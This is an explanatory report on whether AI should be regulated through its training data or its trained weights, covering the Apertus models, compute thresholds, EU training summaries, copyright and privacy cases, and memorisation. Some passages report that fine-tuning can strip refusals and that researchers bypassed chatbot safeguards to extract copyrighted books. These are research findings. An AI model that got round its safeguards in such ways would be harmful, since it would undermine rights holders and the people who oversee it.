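# Regulating AI training data or regulating trained model weights

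## What are training data and trained weights, and what makes either one controllable?

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mainly of numbers, called weights. A computer sets the weights by working through a huge collection of examples, called training data, and adjusting the weights slightly each time until the model predicts the examples well. Training data can be text, images, code, biological sequences or other records. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model and change it.

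Governments can regulate an AI model through its training data or its trained weights. Rules on training data come mostly from copyright law, privacy law and demands for provenance records, which show where data came from, on what terms, and what happened to it afterwards. Rules on weights include security duties for the companies that hold them, export controls, conditions on publishing them, and legal duties that depend on how much computation was used in training. Every rule needs a control point, a stage in making or distributing a model at which a regulator can apply and enforce it.

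### From web pages to a file of weights

Most developers keep the details of training to themselves, but two Swiss universities (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre published theirs for Apertus, a family of language models. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents the first version, which came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The developers prepared the training text in the standard sequence, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes: acquiring text, cleaning it, removing duplicates and filtering for safety.

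The team began with public collections of text and added code and mathematics. Other groups had assembled most of the text collections from Common Crawl, an archive of the web. The raw data totaled hundreds of terabytes from more than a million websites. A rule at this stage can bind several parties. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) distinguishes the producers of data, the aggregators who gather it, the vendors who sell it and the developers who train on it, among others.

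Next came data filtering, which means removing chosen material before training starts. The Apertus team made three main passes:

- **Consent.** Website owners can post a file named robots.txt that tells automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. The team ranked websites by how much text they contributed, took the top million in English and the top million in other languages, and fetched each file as it stood in January 2025. They then removed whatever the file blocked for AI crawlers, including copies from as far back as 2013. This cost about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest (a token is a word or a piece of one).
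- **Personal data.** Pattern-matching software replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers.
- **Toxicity.** Classifiers scored documents in nine languages, and the team dropped the worst 5% in each.

The team treated text as usable if they found no robots.txt file, and this default greatly affects how much data is kept. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), which covers the next version, reports the effect of the opposite default on one large collection of web pages with images. Keeping only images from websites whose robots.txt was on record would have discarded roughly 96% of the collection, while removing only images from websites known to object discarded roughly 2%.

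Next came pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict the next token. This phase covered 15 trillion tokens and used up to 4,096 processors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is commonly approximated as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For the larger Apertus model, that gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the team's more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10²⁴. The team estimates that such a run takes about 90 days on the full set of processors and uses 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A regulator could require notice before a run of this size, or stop it midway. During the run, the team also excluded about 2% of the tokens from the prediction task to limit memorisation. Memorisation is the storing of particular training examples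 in the weights in a way that lets someone extract them later.

A freshly pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers change that by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning can add abilities or restore lost ones, and it is also how a model learns to refuse requests. The main fine-tuning set for Apertus 1.5 held 3.7 million examples, of which only about 16,000 taught refusals. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that later training can reverse the developer's safeguards. A model's tamper resistance is how much effort this takes. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the international scientific assessment of that name, relays the finding that capability improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, so a rule that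 covered only pretraining would miss a growing share of what a model can do.

The trained 70-billion-weight model fits on a cheap memory stick. Xu and colleagues give the size of a working copy as about 1.2 terabytes, but most of that is data needed only for further training. Without that data, the file is 132 gigabytes.

A trained model can then reach the public in two ways. In a hosted service, the weights stay on an operator's servers and customers send requests to them. The operator can log requests, refuse customers or switch the model off. The telecoms company Swisscom offers Apertus this way, according to CyberInsider's *Switzerland launches Apertus, a public open source AI model built for privacy*. Apertus is also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Users of version 1.5 must first accept an acceptable use policy, but the licence lets them alter the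 model and pass copies on. Before release, the team ran manual tests that could have blocked it. These covered, among other things, help with chemical and biological weapons, for which the team also made copies of the model with its refusals removed. Data rules can also apply at release. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) published a summary of Apertus 1.5's training content on the European Union's template. The summary gives 14 July 2026 as the date the model entered the EU market.

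### The tests of a control point

The best-known argument about where in this sequence to intervene is for regulating compute, the processing power used in training, rather than data or weights. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, made it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024). At the time, a US executive order required reports on large training runs and large computing clusters. The Trump administration has since repealed the order, but the paper's four tests are still useful: whether an outsider can detect the thing, whether its holder can exclude others from it, whether a regulator can measure it, and whether only a few parties supply it. The group scored the inputs to AI and the trained model as follows.

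| Test | Compute | Data | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | High |

Compute is relatively easy to control because it is physical. A cluster of 20,000 leading chips draws more than 25 megawatts and occupies a large building with its own cooling and power supply. The Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips at the time, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could build. Compute is also what economists call a rival good, since a chip that is busy with one customer's work can't do another's.

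Data and weights are non-rival. Both are files, and copying them costs almost nothing and takes nothing from the original holder. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem". They cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm as a precedent for the difficulty of restricting information. The "medium" scores for excludability probably average two very different conditions. A holder can exclude nearly everyone while a file is private and secure, but almost nobody once it is public.

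Training data and weights differ in how many people hold them at the start. A new model's weights are created on one organisation's computers at a known time, and only a few dozen organisations train frontier models. Most training data comes from millions of authors and website owners, and is public before any AI developer uses it. This difference is the main reason weights look easier to control, but the advantage ends once the weights are published or stolen. Some data also starts with a single holder, such as a laboratory's unpublished measurements of a virus, and for purposes of control it resembles weights more than web data.

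Training data and trained weights are both hard to measure usefully. A regulator can count the tokens in a dataset or the gigabytes in a weight file, but neither number is a good measure of what the model can do.

Detection is harder still. Running one copy of a model takes little hardware, so Sastry and colleagues considered it extremely difficult to find every computer running a copy. Hausenloy and colleagues make a similar point about data, which people can encrypt, carry on a hard drive or send through covert channels. Having a model's weights doesn't give an inspector access to the data behind them, which is the starting point of *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclosed about pretraining for 41 models. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) says open-weight releases often omit the exact data mixture, the filtering steps,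 the order of training and the sources the developer rejected. Checking a data rule therefore depends on the developer's records, which can be incomplete. For some image collections, the Apertus team had only the address of an image-hosting service and no record of the page where the image had appeared, so it reported that filtering by the owner's wishes was impossible.

Whether anyone can recall something once it has spread matters as much as the four properties Sastry and colleagues scored, but they did not score it. Compute can be recalled, since a cloud provider can cut off a customer in real time, as the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators. But that stops only future calculations. If the training run is over, the weights exist and the customer may have taken them elsewhere.

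Weights behind a hosted service are also controllable, because the operator can withdraw them, but downloaded weights are not. For example, on the web page for its first Apertus release, *Apertus 70B 2509*, Swiss AI asks users to check regularly for a filter that would remove personal data from the model's output when people have requested deletion. It says that no such filter exists yet, and even when one does, nothing will make users install it.

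Developers can withdraw data only from future models, and sometimes not even from those. When website owners raise new objections, Xu and colleagues remove old copies of their pages from the training data. But they built Apertus 1.5 by further training the weights of the first version, which had a cut-off of January 2025. Text whose owners objected after that date may already have shaped those weights.

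### Why a compute threshold is a rule about weights

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties attach to a model or its developer. Sastry and colleagues distinguish two uses of compute measurements. A government can measure a cluster's capacity to find out who could train a large model, or it can measure the operations used to train a particular model to determine whether that model carries duties. The second use doesn't require restricting chips, even though chips perform the operations being counted. Thresholds regulate weights in the sense that the duties usually require developers to test the finished model, report on it, and keep its file secure.

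Compute thresholds measure the training process rather than the file of weights. The larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion weights, used about two-thirds of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. If another developer trained a model of the same size on 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of what Apertus received, the file would be just as large but the compute would be ten times smaller. A regulator therefore can't work out the compute from the file's size and has to get the figure from the developer or the cloud provider.

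Compute is also only a proxy for ability. Sastry and colleagues considered it a good proxy for general-purpose frontier models, but not necessarily for narrow ones. A biological AI model, trained on data such as protein or genome sequences to predict or design biological parts, could matter a great deal even if its training used modest compute. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, further weakens the link between compute and ability, because the second developer benefits from computation that someone else paid for.

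### Protecting people and limiting capabilities

Regulators have two different reasons to care about training data and trained weights. One is to protect the people whose work or personal details end up in training data. The other is to limit what a model can do, especially its dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could help cause large-scale harm, such as assisting with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. Hausenloy and colleagues observe that academic and legal work on data has mostly pursued the first aim, and they propose using data for the second.

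The Apertus filters show how little filtering for consent overlaps with filtering for technical hazards. An openly licensed virology paper on a website that allows crawlers would pass the consent check, and the other two filters seem unlikely to stop it. A novel whose publisher blocks AI crawlers would fail, even though it contains no instructions for making a weapon. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did give a safety reason for filtering early, which is that later training can remove a model's refusals. But their toxicity classifiers were trained on examples of bias, violence and abuse, not technical hazards. The team looked for dangerous capabilities later, by testing the trained weights.

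Current law divides roughly the same way. The Institute for Law & AI considers rules on data suppliers most useful for addressing privacy violations, copyright infringement and biased data. It also cautions that restrictions early in the chain are blunt, since a model's knowledge of virology could help one user speed up vaccine research and another build a weapon.

People usually associate data with rights and weights with danger, but regulators have already acted against weights to protect people's rights. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete entire models over egregious misuse of data. Conversely, a data rule might keep a model from acquiring a dangerous capability if the knowledge behind that capability is in a small number of identifiable datasets.

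A government choosing where to act needs to know which control point tracks dangerous capabilities, so that its rules catch the models that could do serious harm. It also needs to know how each one can fail. Someone might copy a file, leave a dataset unrecorded or fine-tune a model at low cost. Controls can also fail where data and weights overlap, because weights can contain memorised training data and a model's outputs can become training data for the next model.

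## What do today's rules on training data require?

Copyright law limits what developers may copy, and privacy law limits how they use personal data. Newer transparency laws require them to publish a summary of their training data. China also expects developers to reject sources that contain too much unlawful content. If these rules affect dangerous capabilities, they do so largely as a side effect.

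### The European opt-out

Training starts with copying, and copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine works they can lawfully access, and owners can't refuse. Article 4 lets anyone else, including commercial developers, do the same for any purpose unless the owner expressly reserves their rights. For work published online, owners have to do this in a machine-readable form, such as a robots.txt file.

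Courts are still deciding what the exceptions cover. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit, for using one of his pictures to compile a dataset for training image models. A Hamburg appeal court ruled that the mining exception covered the dataset, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026).

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, builds on the opt-out. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. A provider must keep a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect opt-outs. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. A Code of Practice and a template for the summary, both from July 2025, fill in the details. The code is voluntary but the template is mandatory, according to *Copyright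 compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. Companies that sign the code promise, among other things, to obey robots.txt and to keep their crawlers off known piracy sites.

### The training summary, field by field

The public summary described in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) must cover all data used at every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, whether or not anyone holds rights in it. A provider must publish the summary by the day the model enters the EU market. If the provider trains the model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of open-weight models have to comply too.

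OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's release, is a good example of how a leading developer fills in the form.

| Field | What the Commission asks for | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Provider | Name, contact details and any EU representative | OpenAI Ireland Ltd |
| 1.2 Model | Version, any earlier model it modifies, EU release date | Modifies no earlier model; 3 September 2026 |
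| 1.3 Size and content | One of three size bands each for text, images, audio and video; types of content; languages; latest collection date | Top band for all four, including more than 10 trillion text tokens; some data as late as August 2026 |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, meaning over 3% of the public data of its type; a description of the rest | Names only Common Crawl |
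| 2.2.1 Licensed data | Whether the provider has licences from rights holders, and for which types of data | Ticks "Other" and describes broad partnerships |
| 2.2.2 Other private data | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Yes, from unnamed third parties |
| 2.3 Crawled data | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by volume | GPTBot, March 2013 to May 2026; kinds of site but no domain names |
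| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider used interactions with the model or its other products | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialised models |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description | Data from staff, vendors and hired professionals |
| 3.1 Opt-outs | Whether the provider signed the code, and how it respects opt-outs | Signed; GPTBot follows robots.txt |
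| 3.2 Illegal content | Measures to avoid or remove it | Keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files |

How much detail the Commission's template requires depends on how secret the Commission considers the source. For licensed data, providers have to do little more than tick a box, because the rights holders already know about the deal. Providers must name public datasets, but they don't have to publish the exact mix of sources or a list of individual works. Open Future, which had drafted its own blueprint for the template, objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission replaced precise figures with broad ranges.

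The domain list matters most to website owners, but it is the part the Commission drafted least well. On the form, companies are supposed to give actual names, such as "example.com", and smaller companies can list just the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. But the accompanying notice refers to a summary in "narrative form", which gives companies room to describe their sources in general terms. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* identifies another gap, since nobody has defined whether "size" means file size, tokens or something else. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer owners who ask about domains that aren't on the list.

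### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and in serious cases it can ask a provider to withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the summary properly, but not whether particular works were in the training data.

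On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable class under the Act, also received questions about their additional duties. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had contacted developers that had published no training summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. More than 30 companies received copyright requests. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request and then risks a fine.

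The prospect of enforcement seems to have produced more summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, could find only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August. The group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by early December, though another 46 models appeared to need a summary and lack one. In August the group had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but by December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published too. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the model came out.

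The quality of the published summaries hasn't kept up with their number. Blankvoort and colleagues score each summary against 242 criteria and combine the scores into grades for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). The summary for GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's and Google's grades are similar, while the highest grades mostly went to small European developers and research groups such as Pleias and the Swiss team behind Apertus. In August the lab reported that no provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without saying which of its dated snapshots they had used, so an owner couldn't check whether a particular page was included.

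The AI Office also has limited staff and more urgent work. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. By October, the first enforcement test concerned incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

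### Fair use in the United States

US copyright law has no opt-out for data mining. Developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case, so a developer learns whether its training was lawful only after someone sues. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. A "transformative" use, which gives the material a new purpose or character, is more likely to be fair.

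Judges have disagreed about whether training on copyrighted books without permission is lawful. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup held that it was fair use to train a language model on books and to scan books the company had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated copies. The parties later settled. Two days after that ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm. But he wrote that training on protected books without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes Meta's win to the plaintiffs' "poor lawyering". As of his July summary, no one had taken the fair-use ruling to an early appeal, and the court had scheduled a trial on other issues.

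*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* went further. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a ruling that the start-up Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Headnotes are editors' short statements of the legal points in a judgment, and Ross had used them to build a legal search tool. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, treated the dispute as an ordinary copyright case in which Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor".

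Rights holders and their critics disagree about how far the ruling reaches. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, a trade group, Madigan (2026) expects the reasoning to carry over to chatbots. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the headnotes should not have been protected, because there are only so many ways to state a point of law. Ross's tool didn't generate text, and it served the same customers as Westlaw. A general-purpose model competes less directly with most of its sources, and Morrison Foerster's *AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation* (2026) reported in February that judges were coming to agree that training one is highly transformative. The ruling therefore looks most threatening to a developer whose product replaces the source, such as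 a legal database or a news service.

It also binds trial courts only in the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. *The New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft* is before a court in New York. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) counts dozens of suits moving towards major rulings.

### Personal data

Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, anyone who processes information about an identifiable person needs a lawful basis, even if the person posted the information publicly. Consent is one basis, but a developer can't realistically ask everyone whose name appears in a web archive. Most developers rely instead on "legitimate interests", which has a three-step test. The developer must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and then weigh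 the interest against the rights of the people concerned.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this test to AI in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. The board accepted that legitimate interests can justify both developing and running a model, but only after a case-by-case assessment. A developer fails the necessity step if it could reach the same goal with less personal data. The balancing step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, including whether they knew their information was online. Safeguards can help the developer pass this step, such as excluding risky sources, respecting robots.txt, or giving people time to object before training starts. The board also said regulators must judge model by model whether the finished weights count as personal data.

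In May 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne, Germany, applied the test and refused to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. In a preliminary ruling, it accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis, partly because users could object or make their posts private.

Using sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or sexuality, requires a further exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. This is a problem for developers because any large web crawl will collect some. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to both rules in its Digital Omnibus package. One would confirm in law that developing and running AI can be a legitimate interest, subject to the same weighing of interests, and give people an unconditional right to object. The other would allow sensitive data to remain in a training set if the developer had tried to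 avoid it and removing what remained would take disproportionate effort. A separate part of the package, the AI Omnibus, has already passed. It postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but, as Wilson Sonsini notes, kept the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models.

### Provenance in California and content in China

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, is the nearest US equivalent to the EU summary. It applies to generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets that covers twelve points. These include the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether the material is protected by copyright or contains personal information, and when the developer collected it. The statute sets no penalty of its own.

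AB 2013 improves on the EU form in one respect, by requiring developers to describe how their datasets further the system's intended purpose. A company that added exploit code to improve a model's hacking skills would have to explain this, at least in outline. But the law exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, and systems for national security or defence that only a federal body can use. These exemptions could cover some of the models most relevant to cyberattacks.

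Among these rules, only China's require tests of the content itself. Under the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies offering services to the public must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have a legal ground for using personal information. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets numerical thresholds for these general duties. Before collecting from a source, a developer checks a sample and should not use the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy" information. The developer repeats the check on the data it has collected. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the complete training data, and at least 96% must pass.

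The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not compulsory. In practice it has more force than a recommendation, because many services offered to the public must submit a security assessment to the authorities before launch, and the standard sets out how to do one.

A percentage test works well for harms that grow with volume, such as propaganda or pornography, but poorly for technical hazards. A website with a million pages could hold 40,000 unlawful ones and still pass, but a handful of detailed protocols might be enough to teach a model something dangerous. Most such protocols wouldn't count towards the 5% anyway, because the risks the standard lists are mainly subversion, terrorism, obscenity, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, and an ordinary virology paper involves none of them.

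### Reading one summary for signs of danger

Suppose an official worried about biological or cyber misuse has only OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra. It would tell the official that:

- The text included source code, technical documentation and scientific material, and the crawled sites included research and patent repositories.
- OpenAI declared no type of data beyond text, images, audio and video. That makes a separate collection of, say, laboratory instrument readings unlikely, but a genome written out in letters would count as text.
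- Some of the data was as recent as August 2026, so it could cover newly published software flaws.
- Earlier OpenAI models generated some of the training data, and specialised models may have produced coding examples. The official could look up the safety tests of the named models.

It would not tell the official:

- Whether the data included virology methods, pathogen genomes or working exploits, or in what quantity.
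- What the "safety" filters removed. The Commission's field on filtering concerns content that is illegal under EU law, and it excludes choices of data made to increase a model's capability.
- What was in the private datasets. Rare specialist material is most likely to be there.
- Which tasks the hired professionals covered, beyond "real-world knowledge work".
- How much compute the training took, how the model performed in tests, or how well OpenAI protects the weights.

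The day after the date on the summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The official could not have predicted this from the data summary. The size bands don't help either, because, as Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* points out, SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion weights, is in the same top band for text as the frontier systems.

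The public summary works poorly as a warning because the Commission designed it mainly to help people exercise their rights. An official at the AI Office could learn much more, because providers also keep confidential technical documentation that the office can request. The office can also ask providers about risk and test the model directly.

### Do these rules limit capability by accident?

Data rules could still make models weaker by removing material or raising its price. The best direct evidence comes from *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), by Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Apertus. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on web data with and without the sites that had opted out of AI crawling. The models performed almost equally well on general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers reduced performance in specialised fields, including biomedical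 research.

This is consistent with Apertus, where respecting opt-outs removed only a small share of the text. The web is repetitive, so when one site drops out, others usually cover the same common facts, but specialist knowledge is harder to replace. The experiments used small models, though, and a large developer can license journals that a research team has to leave out.

Industry makes a stronger claim. Pinsent Masons' *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged* covers an open letter in which 49 technologists, academics and executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, warned that Europe was falling behind because regulators made inconsistent decisions about data. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), Ross told the Third Circuit that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security. Both claims come from parties with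 an interest in looser rules, and neither measures lost capability. Ross's case is better evidence that copyright can keep a small company's product off the market, since Ross shut down its service in 2021 and blamed the expense of the lawsuit.

At the frontier, however, the evidence suggests that restrictions on data don't prevent developers from training highly capable models. OpenAI describes measures to respect opt-outs, exclude piracy sites and reduce personal information in Astra's training data, yet that data still reached the top size band for every type, and the model reached a record level of cyber capability. OpenAI's summary lists partnerships, user interactions, output from earlier models and paid experts as sources that can replace excluded data. Alsup's distinction between bought and pirated books implies a similar result in the US, since a company that loses access to free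 copies can buy them. Buying them raises costs, mostly burdening the developers with the least money.

If opt-outs accidentally affect dangerous capabilities, they most likely do so in biology, where Fan and colleagues found that opt-outs mattered. Even there, they would be a poor safeguard, because they depend on what publishers want rather than on how hazardous a paper is. Copyright rules would also let a publisher that had opted out license its papers to a wealthy developer at any time.

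## If data was used unlawfully, what happens to the weights trained on it?

Training has usually long finished by the time a court or regulator establishes that a developer misused data, and the model may already have millions of users. The court or regulator can order the developer to pay, delete the dataset, or delete or alter the model. Deleting or altering the model is easier to justify if the weights still contain the data, and whether they do is partly a technical question.

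### How weights come to contain training data

A model can't store everything it was trained on. The training text for the larger Apertus model came to about 60 terabytes, at four bytes per token, which is roughly 450 times the size of its weights. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated the storage limit at about 3.6 bits per weight by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn and so have to be memorised. If that held for a model with 70 billion weights, it could memorise about 32 gigabytes, or one sixtieth of a bit for each token Apertus was trained on.

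Models divide that capacity unevenly. Each time a passage comes up in training, the computer adjusts the weights to make each token in it a little more probable given the tokens before it. A single appearance usually leaves little trace, because adjustments for millions of other passages follow. If the same passage appears hundreds of times, the adjustments add up until the model predicts every token with near certainty. Song lyrics and famous novels are at particular risk of being memorised because so many websites quote them. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Larger models also memorise more.

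Researchers measure memorisation through extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce its training text. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes extraction as the observable consequence of memorisation. A common test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from the training data and calculates how likely it is to produce the next 50 exactly. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a 99% chance, it will reproduce the whole excerpt about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 90% per token, the figure drops to about 0.5%. A high probability is strong evidence of memorisation, because a model is very unlikely to match 50 tokens of a novel by chance. A low probability is weaker evidence that the text is absent, because another test might still extract it.

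*Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce excerpts covering 42% of the first Harry Potter novel at least half the time, compared with 4.4% for an earlier Llama model of similar size. The newer model had memorised far less of most books, including only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the lawsuit against Meta.

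Hosted services add safeguards against reproducing protected text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such services in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026). Without bypassing any safeguards, they recovered 76.8% of the same Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. They had to bypass safeguards to extract 95.8% of one book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing after about 4%. The settings differed for each service, so the figures can't be used to rank the models, all of which are now old. The results do show that a chatbot's refusal to reproduce a text is poor evidence about what its weights contain.

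### Two courts on whether weights are a copy

If the weights count as a copy of a protected work, then storing or distributing them can infringe copyright even when nobody prompts the model to reproduce the work. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart and reached opposite conclusions on whether weights count as a copy.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI in Munich over lyrics by nine German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple queries. The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in reproducible form. In the translation published in CEPIC's *Groundbreaking Ruling* (2025), the judges said memorisation occurs when models "completely adopt the training data" as well as extracting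 information from it. They held that storing the lyrics in the models and outputting them through the chatbot were both acts of reproduction.

The judges also rejected OpenAI's defense under the EU's text and data mining exception, which they applied to copies made while building a dataset but not to training the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). They ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics or storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI has appealed to Munich's higher regional court.

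The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK. It kept a claim for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "article" that is an infringing copy. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights could qualify. But she found that the weights had never stored the pictures' visual information, only patterns and features learned from them, according to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025). She therefore held that a model that "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" (quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*) was not an infringing copy.

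Much of the disagreement comes from the evidence. GEMA could show the chatbot reproducing lyrics, while the London judge found that the model before her stored no works. An English court might well decide differently if a language model could recite half a novel. But the legal tests differ too. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, criticises the Munich judges for treating statistical representations as equivalent to fixed copies, so that the mere possibility of reconstructing a work was enough. That objection has some force when only an elaborate procedure can recover the text, but it is much weaker when lyrics appear in response to a simple request. A compressed music file doesn't contain a song in readable form either, but it still counts as a copy.

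The London appeal could go further than the Munich ruling. In December 2025 the High Court let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues that the term doesn't require an actual copy to exist, and the judge said the point has "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. UK law treats an imported article as infringing if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. If that rule covers weights that store no copies, a model trained abroad on unlicensed pictures could be unlawful to import even if it had memorised none of them. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case.

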